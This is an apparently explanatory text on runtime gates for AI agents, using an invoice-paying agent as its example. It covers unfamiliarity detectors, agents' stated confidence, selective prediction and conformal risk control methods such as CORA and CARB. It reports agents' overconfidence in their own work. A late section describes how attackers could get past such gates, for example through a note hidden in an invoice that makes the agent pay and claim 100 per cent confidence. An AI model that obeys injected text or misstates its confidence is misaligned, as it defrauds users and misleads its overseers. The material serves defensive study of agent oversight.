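Density scores measure how rare an input's properties are. Dario and colleagues measured the brightness, colour saturation, pixel variety and number of edges of every training image, and fitted a curve to each property. Their detector rejects an image if any of its four values is among the most extreme, such as the outermost 1 per cent. If each test rejects 1 per cent of ordinary images, the four together reject between 1 and 4 per cent.

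Distance scores treat each input as a point in space and measure how far it lies from the ordinary ones. The coordinates usually come from inside the neural network. One common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here z is the list of coordinates for the new input, μ is the average over the training examples, and Σ describes how the coordinates vary together. Dividing by Σ gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary inputs vary little. For example, invoices with more items usually have more words. If an invoice has 3 items and 600 words, both numbers may be common on their own, so a detector that tests one property at a time would accept it. Its Mahalanobis distance would be large because the combination is rare.

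An agent can get unusual inputs right and ordinary ones wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The network was right on 93.7 per cent of the original test images, 80.4 per cent after the researchers doubled the brightness, and 37.9 per cent after they quadrupled it. A detector that accepted only the original images would discard about four right answers for each wrong one at double brightness, and would still let through the 6.3 per cent of originals that the network got wrong.

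One study compared six detectors across 54 combinations of image dataset and network. It concluded that excellent results at spotting unfamiliar images can give a false impression of safety and do not show which detector is best at catching the network's errors. It recommends judging a detector by the errors it stops. Detectors also did better when their reference examples left out training images that the network had misclassified.

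An invoice printed on pink paper may look unlike any invoice in the tests and still be easy to read. An invoice for 1.200,00 differs from a familiar one by only two punctuation marks, which barely change a score computed over the whole page.

### Why nobody can measure the misses

A company can measure how often a detector of unfamiliar invoices raises false alarms by running it on ordinary invoices, but this doesn't show how many unfamiliar ones it would miss. Suppose the company trains the detector on 10,000 ordinary invoices. If the unfamiliar invoices that arrive later are handwritten, the detector scores them as far from its training data and catches nearly all of them. If they are typed with unfamiliar punctuation, the same detector scores them as close and misses nearly all of them. The training data are identical in both cases, so the company can't use them to tell which will happen.

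Collecting more ordinary invoices does not help, because they contain no information about which unfamiliar inputs the system will receive. Any guarantee of a low miss rate therefore needs an assumption about what those inputs will look like.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) argues that developers can compare learned detectors on particular datasets, but cannot justify an absolute figure in a safety argument for how many out-of-scope uses a detector will catch. They can justify such a figure for a simple rule. In the paper's example, a vehicle component is meant only for Germany, and half of all out-of-scope uses happen abroad. A location check that recognises 99 per cent of those catches 49.5 per cent of all out-of-scope uses. A learned detector might catch more.

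### What "validated" can mean for a general model

A detector needs a reference set to compare new inputs with. The runway system had 6,410 training images that its developers had checked against the operating conditions. A company that uses a general language model has no list of the text and images it was trained on. The training data is also so broad that almost any invoice would resemble something in it, even a handwritten one that the model can't read reliably.

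Even for smaller networks, the idea of an input being within the training data is vague. Guérin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, with data as complex as images, even ordinary test examples fall outside the region that the training examples span, which leaves only the training examples themselves unambiguously inside.

The researchers mention a clearer alternative, which counts a set of inputs as out of distribution for a model if the model's accuracy on that set falls below a threshold the user chooses. By the same logic, a validated domain is a class of inputs on which tests have shown a low enough error rate. The reference set is then the company's own test records, which it has.

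The number of tests needed depends on the cost of an error. In the earlier example, letting the agent pay was worthwhile only if its error rate was below 0.6 per cent. If the true rate were 0.6 per cent, the chance of getting all n randomly chosen invoices right would be 0.994ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 498. About 500 test payments without a mistake would therefore support, with 95 per cent confidence, the claim that the error rate is below 0.6 per cent, provided that future invoices come from the same mix.

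This result describes the class as a whole. Suppose the agent misreads every typed invoice with the unfamiliar punctuation, a recognisable kind that makes up one in 200. The error rate over all typed invoices is then 0.5 per cent, which is still low enough. The company has to notice the pattern and remove those invoices from the domain.

Developers with access to the model's internals can look for more direct evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the network's internal representation contains the features on which its answers normally rely. If those features are missing, the system should discard the answer, even if the image looks normal and the answer is confident. A company that uses a language model through its maker's servers usually can't see these internals.

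### Asking the agent how confident it is

A system can ask the agent to estimate its chance of success, which requires neither a reference set nor access to the model's internals. The estimates may be too high overall, but a gate can correct this by comparing past estimates with past results. No correction can help if the agent gives much the same estimate for tasks it completes and tasks it fails.

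Researchers use a score called AUROC to measure how well a system's confidence separates its successes from its failures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks that each required changes to about four files. For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, after reading the finished code, or after reading the code with an instruction to look for bugs. The second agent could read files but not run anything.

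| Model | Tasks solved | Average confidence after reading the code | AUROC before the work | AUROC after reading the code | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three were far too confident, and none separated successes from failures well. Seeing the finished code did not help, although with only 100 tasks the differences between the AUROC columns could be chance. In one case, an agent that had seen only the task estimated a 45 per cent chance of success because the exact name of a browser setting would be hard to know. An agent that read the finished code found it sound and estimated 82 per cent, but the code failed.

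Looking for bugs reduced the share of failed attempts that received at least 70 per cent confidence from 72 to 45 per cent. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, confidence fell about equally for good and bad code, so adjusting the confidence scores afterwards could have achieved as much. A second opinion did not help much either, because before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87 per cent of tasks, and they were right on only 13 per cent of those.

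A stronger model could look well calibrated without being any better at predicting which tasks it will fail. If it solved 80 per cent of the tasks and kept predicting a 77 per cent chance of success for each, its average prediction would be nearly right, but the gate still couldn't use those predictions to select which tasks to stop.

### When confidence becomes informative

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five open-weight models for their confidence at every step of long research tasks, most of which involved finding obscure facts on the web. Halfway through, the agents' average confidence was 77 per cent, but only 31 per cent of the runs succeeded. None of the confidence measures, which included several that the researchers calculated from the probabilities of the model's words, had an average AUROC above 0.60 at that point. At the last step, the AUROC of the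 agents' stated confidence rose to 0.85, but their average confidence was still too high, at 65 per cent.

The researchers attribute the late rise to agents changing direction. In one benchmark, agents abandoned their line of search at least once in 87 per cent of runs. An agent's confidence in a line of search that it later drops has little bearing on the final answer.

Agents changed direction less often on command-line tasks, where earlier actions constrain later ones. Their confidence halfway through was also more informative, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested.

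At the end of the command-line tasks, AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.87, well above what Kaddour and colleagues found for finished code. The models and tasks were different, but the command-line agents also had more evidence, because they had run their commands and seen the results, while Kaddour's reviewers could only read the code. If the extra evidence explains the gap, a gate should collect the agent's confidence after the agent has tested its work, such as by checking that the items on an invoice add up to the total.

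A gate must also decide before the action takes effect. This works for the invoice agent, which can read and check everything before it pays. If an agent changes live records throughout a task, the gate has to judge it earlier, when its confidence is less informative.

Having a model check its own answers does not always help. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had small open models answer multiple-choice questions and then judge whether their answers were right. On difficult science questions, Qwen-7B's judgments had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.56 for its answer probabilities. On questions designed to expose common misconceptions, TinyLlama's judgments had an AUROC of 0.36, compared with 0.56 for its answer probabilities. An AUROC of 0.36 is worse than chance, meaning the model tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A likely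 reason is that a model with a false belief uses the same belief to check its answer.

### Training a model to hand work over

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. They used six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Without training, two of these models chose to attempt all 722 problems in a programming test, although one solved only 56 per cent on a single try and the other 68 per cent.

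The researchers scored the choices with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to both decisions and so penalises a model that always attempts the problem. On mathematics and science questions, scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.74 before training, out of a maximum of 1. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct choices, raised them to between 0.57 and 0.89 without reducing the models' ability to solve problems. Models trained to imitate the correct label alone kept, on average, only about a third of their ability in mathematics and a fifth in science.

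The skill partly carried over to new subjects. Training on mathematics or science raised the same two models' scores on the programming test, from 0.36 to as much as 0.64 for one and from 0.41 to as much as 0.63 for the other. The skill was also specific to the model. When the researchers used an 8-billion-parameter model's choices for a 1.7-billion-parameter one, the smaller model took on 11 percentage points more problems than it could solve.

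These models learned a looser standard than a payment gate needs, because a mathematics problem counted as within a model's ability if at least one of five attempts was right. An agent that reads an invoice correctly once in five tries isn't competent to pay it, so the company would have to train with labels based on its own error limit.

### Unsure of the action or unsure of the request

An agent paying invoices may have low confidence because a scan is blurred or because the request, such as "pay the usual suppliers", is ambiguous. A clerk can read the original invoice, but only the user can clarify the request. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore had agents report two numbers at each step, one for confidence in the next action and one for the ambiguity of the request. If the ambiguity score reached 0.5, the agent had to ask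 the user.

Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks and removed a detail, such as the colour of a product, from half of the requests. Each model received an F1 score, which combines the share of its questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete requests that prompted a question. Using the two numbers instead of a single confidence figure raised the average score by about 0.28. Scores varied widely between models. GLM-4.7 scored 0.76 on the shopping tasks, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.15 because it asked about only 11 per cent of the incomplete requests. On the household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked about roughly 48 per cent of the incomplete requests, and 94 per cent of its questions were necessary.

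Asking for a separate confidence number for the request did not correct overconfidence in the action. Across benchmarks and ways of asking, GPT-5.1's stated confidence differed from its success rate by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points. The extra questions also took some attention away from the task, and average success fell from 28.6 per cent with the simplest confidence prompt to 27.0 per cent when the prompt asked for two numbers.

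Matsnev also found that multiplying an agent's confidence across all steps predicted success on the household tasks very well, with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.96. But the number of steps alone did better, at 0.96 to 0.99, because failed runs were longer. A company that tests a confidence score should compare it with a measure as simple as step count before paying for the extra model calls.

### Which refusals each signal supports

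A failed operating condition justifies a firm refusal. The gate can report which condition failed, and the company can decide in advance who takes over. An invoice in two currencies goes to a clerk even if the agent might have read it correctly, because the company has no evidence that the agent reads such invoices reliably.

A high unfamiliarity score is weaker evidence that a task is outside the agent's competence, since many unusual inputs are easy. It is reason to hold the payment while a clerk checks the agent's reading against the invoice. The company can then add the result to its test records, and enough similar results may justify adding or removing a condition.

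Low confidence just before the final action is good evidence of failure. In the research tasks that Li and colleagues studied, 95 per cent of the runs with confidence below 80 per cent at that point failed. Of the runs with confidence that low halfway through, 68 per cent failed, barely above the overall failure rate of 62 per cent, so stopping them then would have been little better than stopping runs at random.

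High confidence is much weaker evidence of success. The same cut-off at the end caught only 46 per cent of the failures, which implies that roughly half of the runs above it also failed. The company could raise the cut-off, but choosing one that guarantees a given error rate requires further statistical work. A gate shouldn't let an agent's confidence override a failed operating condition. If the agent is unsure about the request, the gate should ask the user, because a clerk who reads the invoice correctly still doesn't know which suppliers the user meant.

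### When an attacker controls the input

Whoever writes the invoice controls most of what the operating conditions test. A fraudster can meet those conditions by typing the invoice, using one currency and sending a sharp scan. Conditions are harder to fake if the gate gets its facts from another source, as it does for the software versions. But those facts may give no information about the altered part, just as the aircraft's position gave none about fog in the image.

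A fraudster can also evade a detector of unfamiliar inputs by copying an ordinary invoice. Attackers can make an image network give a wrong answer by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. Dario and colleagues treat these attacks as errors on familiar inputs and assign them to monitors that examine the network's internals or output. An attacker could instead overload the clerks with many odd-looking but harmless invoices. If the clerks behave like the testers who saw one permission prompt after another, they will check later invoices less carefully.

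The agent's stated confidence is the signal most exposed to manipulation, because the model that reports it has just read the attacker's text. If a note hidden in an invoice can make the agent pay, it may also make the agent report 100 per cent confidence. A second model acting as a judge may not help if it reads the same note. Bensalem and colleagues warn that an adversarial prompt can defeat several safety layers at once when they share a language model, and that using different models offers only partial protection because their training data overlap. The runtime check could ask for a confidence estimate before any model reads the invoice, so that the attacker could not influence it, but the agent would not yet know whether the handwriting is legible.

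## What does selective prediction guarantee when the output is an action?

A competence check gives each proposed action a score, such as the agent's stated confidence. The company still has to choose a cut-off, and it wants to know how many mistakes will get past it. Selective prediction is the branch of statistics that deals with this choice. A selective system handles the cases it is likely to get right and passes the rest to someone else. Researchers developed the theory for systems that classify images or answer questions, where one output doesn't affect the next. An agent's actions vary in their consequences and build on one another, so a guarantee designed for single answers may be weaker than it seems when applied to them.

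### Chow's rule

The oldest rule is Chow's, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). A system should decide a case itself only if the expected loss from an error is below the cost of passing the case on. By this comparison of e × L with r, the invoice agent was competent to file a blurred invoice but not to pay it. If reviews cost 5 euros each, the agent should pay an invoice without review only when its chance of error is below 1 per cent for a mistake that would cost 500 euros, or below 10 per cent for one that would cost 50. Chow's rule picks the option with the lower expected cost in every case, so no other rule has a lower expected cost overall.

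A system can follow the rule without knowing the exact chance of error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers, where passing a case on is a fifth as bad as a mistake. The system should answer whenever the probability of being right exceeds 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. Similarly, a payment gate has to determine only whether the risk is above or below 1 per cent.

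Chow's rule depends on the estimates falling on the correct side of the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. Language models' estimates are often badly wrong. For example, GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 73 per cent confidence on a set of tasks but solved 35 per cent of them. The company therefore needs a way to set the threshold from past results without assuming that the scores are accurate.

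### Coverage and selective risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied how much accuracy a system gains by declining cases. The trade-off is between coverage, the share of cases the system handles itself, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases. If the gate lets the agent pay 400 of 1,000 invoices and 8 of those payments are wrong, coverage is 40 per cent and selective risk is 2 per cent. The 600 invoices that go to clerks do not affect selective risk.

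Chow's rule requires a numerical penalty for each mistake and each review. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative that requires only a limit on selective risk and maximizes coverage within that limit. This suits a company that knows what error rate it can tolerate but can't assign a penalty to an error.

Selective risk is hard to interpret without coverage, the share of questions a model answers. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5 per cent of questions and gets 99 per cent of those right with one that answers 80 per cent and gets 90 per cent of those right. The second model might do just as well as the first if it answered only the 5 per cent it was most confident about.

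The researchers therefore made their comparisons at equal coverage. They tested TruthRL, which trains a model to decide when to abstain, against a threshold applied from outside to the same starting model. TruthRL gave fewer wrong answers because it answered questions better, not because it chose better when to abstain. The starting model would have got about 84 per cent of the questions TruthRL declined wrong, and the outside threshold did equally well with the best confidence measure. TruthRL's coverage barely changed when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining, whereas a company can change an outside threshold at any time.

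### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold can look safe on a set of test cases by luck. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv dealt with this for neural networks by using an upper confidence limit on the error rate in place of the observed rate. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, take the same approach with language models:

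1. Fix a list of K candidate thresholds before looking at the test results.
2. For each threshold, count the test answers it would accept and how many of them are wrong.
3. From these counts, calculate an upper limit on the true error rate that holds with probability at least 1 − δ/K.
4. Choose the most permissive threshold whose upper limit is within the target. If there is none, report that the target is unattainable.

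With probability at least 1 − δ, any threshold this procedure returns has a selective risk within the target. Dividing δ by K corrects for testing K thresholds, since each one is another chance to pass by luck. To support a 1 per cent target with 95 per cent confidence, a single threshold needs at least 299 accepted test invoices without a mistake. If there are ten candidate thresholds, each needs at least 528. Dong and Shinnou's pseudocode omits the division and takes its thresholds from the test scores themselves, so a company that copied it could not rely on their theorem.

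Failing to divide δ among the candidate thresholds may matter in practice. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, chose among 100 thresholds without dividing it. The error rate was meant to exceed 10 per cent in at most 5 per cent of trials, but with the model Qwen3-4B it did so in 11 per cent. Chance variation in the test questions probably explains some of the difference.

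### CORA: a budget for harmful actions

Conformal risk control is a related method that limits an average loss. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that operate a mobile phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Before each action, a model called the Guardian scores the action's risk from 0 to 1, using the user's goal, the screen, the recent history and the proposed action. If the score is no higher than a threshold τ, the action runs. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, recommends what to do instead. Harm here includes unauthorised actions, such as following instructions in a malicious pop-up, and the agent's own mistakes, such as choosing the wrong recipient.

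To set τ, CORA uses n past actions that people or an automated judge have labelled as harmful or harmless. For each one, the loss Lᵢ(τ) is 1 if the action is harmful and its score would have let it run, and 0 otherwise. CORA picks the largest τ for which

(L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the risk budget. With 499 labelled actions and a budget of 2 per cent, the sum in brackets can be at most 10. The extra 1 uses up one of these, so the threshold may let through at most 9 harmful actions from the calibration set.

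The guarantee is that the next proposed action has at most a 2 per cent chance of being both harmful and executed. It depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the 499 old actions and the new one is equally likely, as if someone had shuffled all 500 and set one aside. The proof compares τ with a threshold that nobody can calculate in practice:

1. Let τ* be the most permissive threshold that would let through at most 10 harmful actions out of all 500.
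2. CORA's τ lets through at most 9 of the 499. Even if the new action is harmful and runs, the total is at most 10, so τ is no more permissive than τ*.
3. The new action is equally likely to be any of the 500. Its chance of being one of the harmful actions that τ* lets through is therefore at most 10/500, or 2 per cent.
4. A stricter threshold never lets through more harm, so the same limit holds for τ.

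The 1 in the formula accounts for the possibility that the new action is harmful. The result holds no matter how poor the risk scores are, because bad scores only lower τ and reduce coverage.

### What the budget limits

The 2 per cent is a share of all proposed actions, including those that the gate blocks. If the gate lets through 40 per cent of proposals, harmful actions can make up to 2/40, or 5 per cent, of those that run. If it lets through 10 per cent, they can make up as much as 20 per cent.

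Feng and colleagues describe a stronger guarantee, writing that a user can set α to 0.01 to ensure that, on average, no more than 1 per cent of autonomous actions are harmful. A reader would take this as a limit on selective risk, which the formula does not provide. At 40 per cent coverage, an α of 0.01 allows up to 2.5 per cent of autonomous actions to be harmful.

Selective risk cannot simply replace the loss in the formula, because step 4 of the proof requires a loss that never falls as the threshold rises. For example, if one threshold lets through 10 actions, one of them harmful, and a higher one adds 10 harmless actions, selective risk falls from 10 to 5 per cent. A company that wants to limit the error rate among executed payments can use Dong and Shinnou's method instead.

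Feng and colleagues tested the calibrated threshold on 1,075 held-out actions with a harm budget of 5 per cent. The gate let 90 per cent of the actions run, and 2.4 per cent of all actions were both harmful and executed. But in a separate comparison of designs for the Diagnostician, 93 per cent of actions ran under the same threshold and harm rose to 5.7 per cent. Perhaps the Diagnostician released some actions that the threshold had stopped. The guarantee covers only the threshold, so harm can exceed the budget if a later step lets blocked actions through.

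The researchers also created Phone-Harm, a benchmark with 150 harmful tasks in 29 apps. Harmful executed actions made up 4.4 per cent of all steps with CORA and 3.6 per cent for the underlying agent without it. CORA executed 80 per cent of steps, compared with 44 per cent for the agent alone. (The paper calls this share "goal achievement", but its definition is that of coverage.) The results do not test the guarantee, because the researchers kept the benchmark separate from the calibration data. They are also hard to interpret because, for three of the eight systems, the reported harm rate among executed steps is lower than the rate among all steps, which is impossible under the paper's definitions.

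On MobileRisk, a public benchmark, CORA detected 76 per cent of unsafe cases, more than any other system tested, but also flagged 54 per cent of the safe ones.

### From single steps to whole tasks

If each step an agent takes carries an independent 1 per cent risk of harm, the chance of at least one harmful action in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5 per cent. To keep the risk for the whole task below 5 per cent, the risk per step would have to be about 0.1 per cent.

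Steps in real tasks are not independent, so the share of tasks involving harm can vary widely even when an average of 1 per cent of steps are harmful. In 100 tasks of 50 steps each, 50 steps are harmful at that rate. If all 50 occur in one task, 1 per cent of tasks involve harm. If each occurs in a different task, 50 per cent do.

Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, show how measuring harm step by step can hide it. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps in each episode, or complete run of a task, and 30 per cent of episodes leak data in the last step. Even in those episodes, only one step in 50 is harmful, so a 2 per cent limit on harmful steps would allow every leak. Labels on single steps can also miss a leak. In the paper's example, an agent opens a confidential certificate, puts one detail from it in a note, and then sends the note to an outsider. Each step may look harmless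 on its own.

### CARB: calibrating on whole episodes

Yu and colleagues' remedy, CARB, applies conformal risk control to episodes. The calibration works as follows:

1. The developer runs the agent without a gate on n tasks and logs every action and result.
2. The developer lists the events that count as harm, such as private data reaching an outside address. CARB records them in what the paper calls a ledger.
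3. For each candidate threshold, a program replays every log and stops just before the first action whose risk score is above the threshold.
4. An episode's loss is 1 if the ledger contains any harm before the stop, and 0 otherwise. Later repairs do not reduce it.
5. The developer picks the largest threshold that satisfies the same formula as CORA's, with episodes in place of actions.

With 499 logged episodes and a 2 per cent risk budget, the threshold may let harm occur in at most 9 of them. The next episode then has at most a 2 per cent chance of including harm before the gate stops it. Steps within an episode may depend on one another in any way, because only whole episodes have to be exchangeable. A small budget requires many logged episodes, since the lowest budget that n episodes can support is 1/(n + 1), or 1 per cent for 99 episodes.

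The test used 984 logged AgentDojo episodes from each of two 14-billion-parameter models. Each of 200 random splits divided the episodes into calibration and test halves. The comparison was a gate built to limit the share of harmful steps per episode.

| Model and budget | Harmful episodes without a gate | Harmful episodes with the step-based gate | Harmful episodes with CARB | Episodes CARB stopped | Tasks completed with CARB |
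|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 5% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 3.5% | 51.5% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 10% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3, 5% | 22.5% | 15.4% | 4.1% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3, 10% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 8.5% | 53.5% | 10.7% |

The step-based gate kept its own measure below 5 per cent throughout, but in three of the four settings there were as many harmful episodes as with no gate. It also judged each action without seeing the earlier ones, which may explain part of the gap. CARB kept the average share of harmful episodes within the budget every time, but agents completed much less work. Without a gate, the Qwen2.5 agent completed 43.6 per cent of its tasks.

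### How much history the gate needs

For the CARB figures in the table, the program that scores each action received a random selection of earlier records. Yu and colleagues also designed G-CARB, which selects the records that link a private source to the proposed action. If an agent is about to send an email, G-CARB keeps the certificate and the note copied from it, and drops an unrelated public task. On AgentDojo, G-CARB did about as well as random selection. Both mostly did better than using the full history, probably because the scoring rules add risk for any private record the program receives, even an unrelated one.

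The researchers constructed tests with 80 leaks and 240 harmless episodes, some of which resembled leaks because they contained a private read and an unrelated public email. Every gate stopped all the leaks, but the choice of records affected how many harmless episodes each gate stopped. G-CARB stopped none, the gate with full history stopped a third, and the gate with random records stopped two thirds.

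Yu and colleagues also prove that missing history makes some errors unavoidable. If a gate receives the same evidence for a harmful email and a harmless one, it has to treat them alike. Suppose 20 per cent of such emails are leaks and the budget is 5 per cent. The gate can then let through at most a quarter of the emails, so it must block at least three quarters of the harmless ones.

CARB limits only the harms in its ledger. Nobody has independently checked the AgentDojo ledger for errors, and it detects leaked data partly by matching exact text, so it can miss a paraphrase. The guarantee also assumes that the gate gives the agent no feedback before stopping the episode. Claude Code's auto mode instead explains each refusal and lets the agent try something else. After a refusal, the agent would take actions that do not appear in logs made without a gate, so a developer would have to calibrate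 on episodes that include refusals.

### When the inputs change

Exchangeability fails when new cases differ from those in the calibration set. Salem and colleagues chose a threshold for Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, with an error limit of 10 per cent. Under the original prompt, 7.3 per cent of accepted answers were wrong. With the same threshold but a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step, 20.3 per cent were wrong. Recalibrating on examples from the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7 per cent but reduced coverage from 67 to 36 per cent. A more formal wording of the prompt hardly changed the results, so a company can't tell from the size of an edit whether it needs to recalibrate.

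The invoice company would face the same problem after changing its scanning software. A sudden change in coverage can be a warning, as in Salem's test, where coverage fell from 87 to 67 per cent as soon as the prompt changed. But the agent can also make new errors with high confidence, without changing coverage. To notice those errors, the company needs to keep checking payments, including some that the gate let through.

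If the company knows what has changed, it can adjust the calibration. CORA gives more weight to calibration cases from apps that have become more common. This corrects for a change in the mix of apps, but not for a new screen layout within an app, unless the weights account for that too. Feng and colleagues do not claim that the adjusted version always keeps the original guarantee.

### When the agent itself changes

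A new version of an agent breaks exchangeability even if the invoices stay the same, because it proposes different actions. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out that this kind of change is unusually well understood, because developers can calculate how likely each version is to choose any action, even though nobody knows in advance how the world will respond to the new one. They can then reweight the old version's results, so that if the new version chooses an action ten times as often, each past result of that action counts ten times as much.

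The method starts from an old version of the agent whose risk is acceptable and limits how far the new version may depart from it. For each action, it takes the smaller of the new version's probability and β times the old version's, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the old version pays 2 per cent of invoices without a purchase order and the new one would pay 20 per cent, setting β = 3 caps the new figure at 6 per cent, which becomes 7 per cent after rescaling. A very small β reproduces the old version, and a very large β reproduces the new one.

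To choose β, the program starts low and raises it for as long as the reweighted risk, plus an allowance for the next case, stays within the budget. It stops at the first value that fails. The usual proof does not apply here, because a higher β can lower the risk as well as raise it. Prinster and colleagues prove a slightly weaker limit:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures the relative change in β if one calibration case were different. With α = 2 per cent, B = 1 and ε = 1 per cent, the limit is just under 3 per cent. The extra term is therefore small compared with a loose budget but can be as large as a tight one.

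In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without the control, the share of proposals that broke the rules for valid sequences rose above 80 per cent as training continued. The control limited this share, and limits somewhat above 60 per cent led to better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Another experiment used a limit of 20 per cent. All these limits are far above the 1 per cent that a payment agent might need, and none of the experiments involved an agent with tools.

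The company would also need the probability that each version gives to each action, which a model's maker may not reveal. Calculating the exact weights is impractical, so the experiments used approximations. The method corrects only for changes in the agent, so the company still has to recalibrate if the suppliers start sending different invoices.

### Attackers and rare disasters

Suppose the calibrated gate lets through 9 harmful payments out of 499. A fraudster who discovers what one of those 9 invoices looked like can send a hundred copies, and the gate may let every one through. The 2 per cent limit was correct for the old mix of invoices but does not cover the new one, because an attacker does not draw cases at random from the company's past invoices.

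Better scores still help. In CORA, the Goal-Lock component fixes the user's goal at the start and has the models treat all text on the screen as untrusted. At one threshold, this reduced harmful executed actions from 5.6 to 1.3 per cent of the total. Goal-Lock makes known attacks less likely to succeed, but it cannot make an attacker's choices exchangeable with past data.

Calibration can also miss rare harms. If one action in 10,000 would be disastrous, there is about a 95 per cent chance that 499 calibration actions include none. In that case, the threshold depends entirely on more common mistakes. CORA's loss also counts every harmful action as 1, whether it costs 50 euros or 500,000.

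Conformal risk control can use a loss that reflects cost, as long as the loss has a known maximum. The invoice company could divide the euros lost on each payment by 5,000, the most that the agent may pay. To limit the average loss to 5 euros per invoice, it would set α to 5/5,000, or 0.1 per cent. α cannot be below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases, so the company would need at least 999 cases even if none of them showed a loss. The calculation depends on the permission check, because without the spending limit the loss would have no known maximum, as is the case for a leak of customer records.

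### Averages that hide bad groups

All these guarantees apply to an average. An agent that misreads every invoice with unfamiliar punctuation can still meet a 1 per cent error limit if only one invoice in 200 has such punctuation. If the share rises to one in 50, the overall error rate exceeds the limit.

Salem and colleagues measured this effect by choosing a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then testing it on a set in which half the questions were hard. With Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded the 10 per cent limit in 47 per cent of trials. They classed questions as hard when the model itself was unsure, which might have exaggerated the problem. When they used another model's uncertainty instead, the error rate still exceeded the limit in 31 per cent of trials.

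Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions reduced the failures to zero, or to 2 per cent with the other definition of difficulty. A stricter version also divides δ among the groups so that the guarantee holds for all of them at once. On the original mix of questions, it lowered coverage from 85 to 48 per cent for Qwen3-4B and from 70 to 48 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

Each group also needs enough test cases. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 accepted cases without an error, so ten kinds of invoice would take 2,990, and more if the company wanted 95 per cent confidence in all ten limits at once. The company will never have enough cases for a kind of invoice it sees five times a year, so a clerk should handle those. It can protect only the groups it has defined.

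### Gates that stop almost everything

A gate that blocks every action satisfies any limit on harm. The Qwen3 agent came close to this under CARB's 5 per cent budget, where 99.2 per cent of its episodes were stopped and it completed 0.2 per cent of tasks. Gemma-3-4B, the weakest model that Salem and colleagues tested, answered 29 per cent of questions under a single threshold and 8 per cent under the group guarantees. In both cases the statistics worked as intended, but the scores did not separate good outputs from bad ones well enough to allow more.

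Chow's rule shows when such caution is worth its cost. When the budget for Qwen3 falls from 10 to 5 per cent, CARB stops about 46 more episodes in every 100 and prevents harm in about 4 more, so preventing each additional harm takes roughly ten extra handovers. If a handover costs 5 euros, the tighter budget saves money only when a harmful episode costs more than about 50 euros. The company would then be right to choose it, even though the agent would do almost none of the work.

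## Does one joint check catch errors that two separate checks miss?

The invoice company can run separate permission and competence checks, either of which can stop a payment, or it can build a joint gate, which makes one decision based on both questions. In many cases, the two designs stop exactly the same payments.

### When both answers are certain

If the company knows for certain whether each action is permitted and whether the agent is competent to perform it, a joint check catches no errors that two separate checks miss. A joint check allows an action only when both conditions hold. Two checks in series allow the same actions, because an action must pass the first to reach the second. The same is true with more conditions. Tran-Truong and colleagues built DelegateGuard to deny an action if any one of six conditions fails, and six separate programs could make the same decisions.

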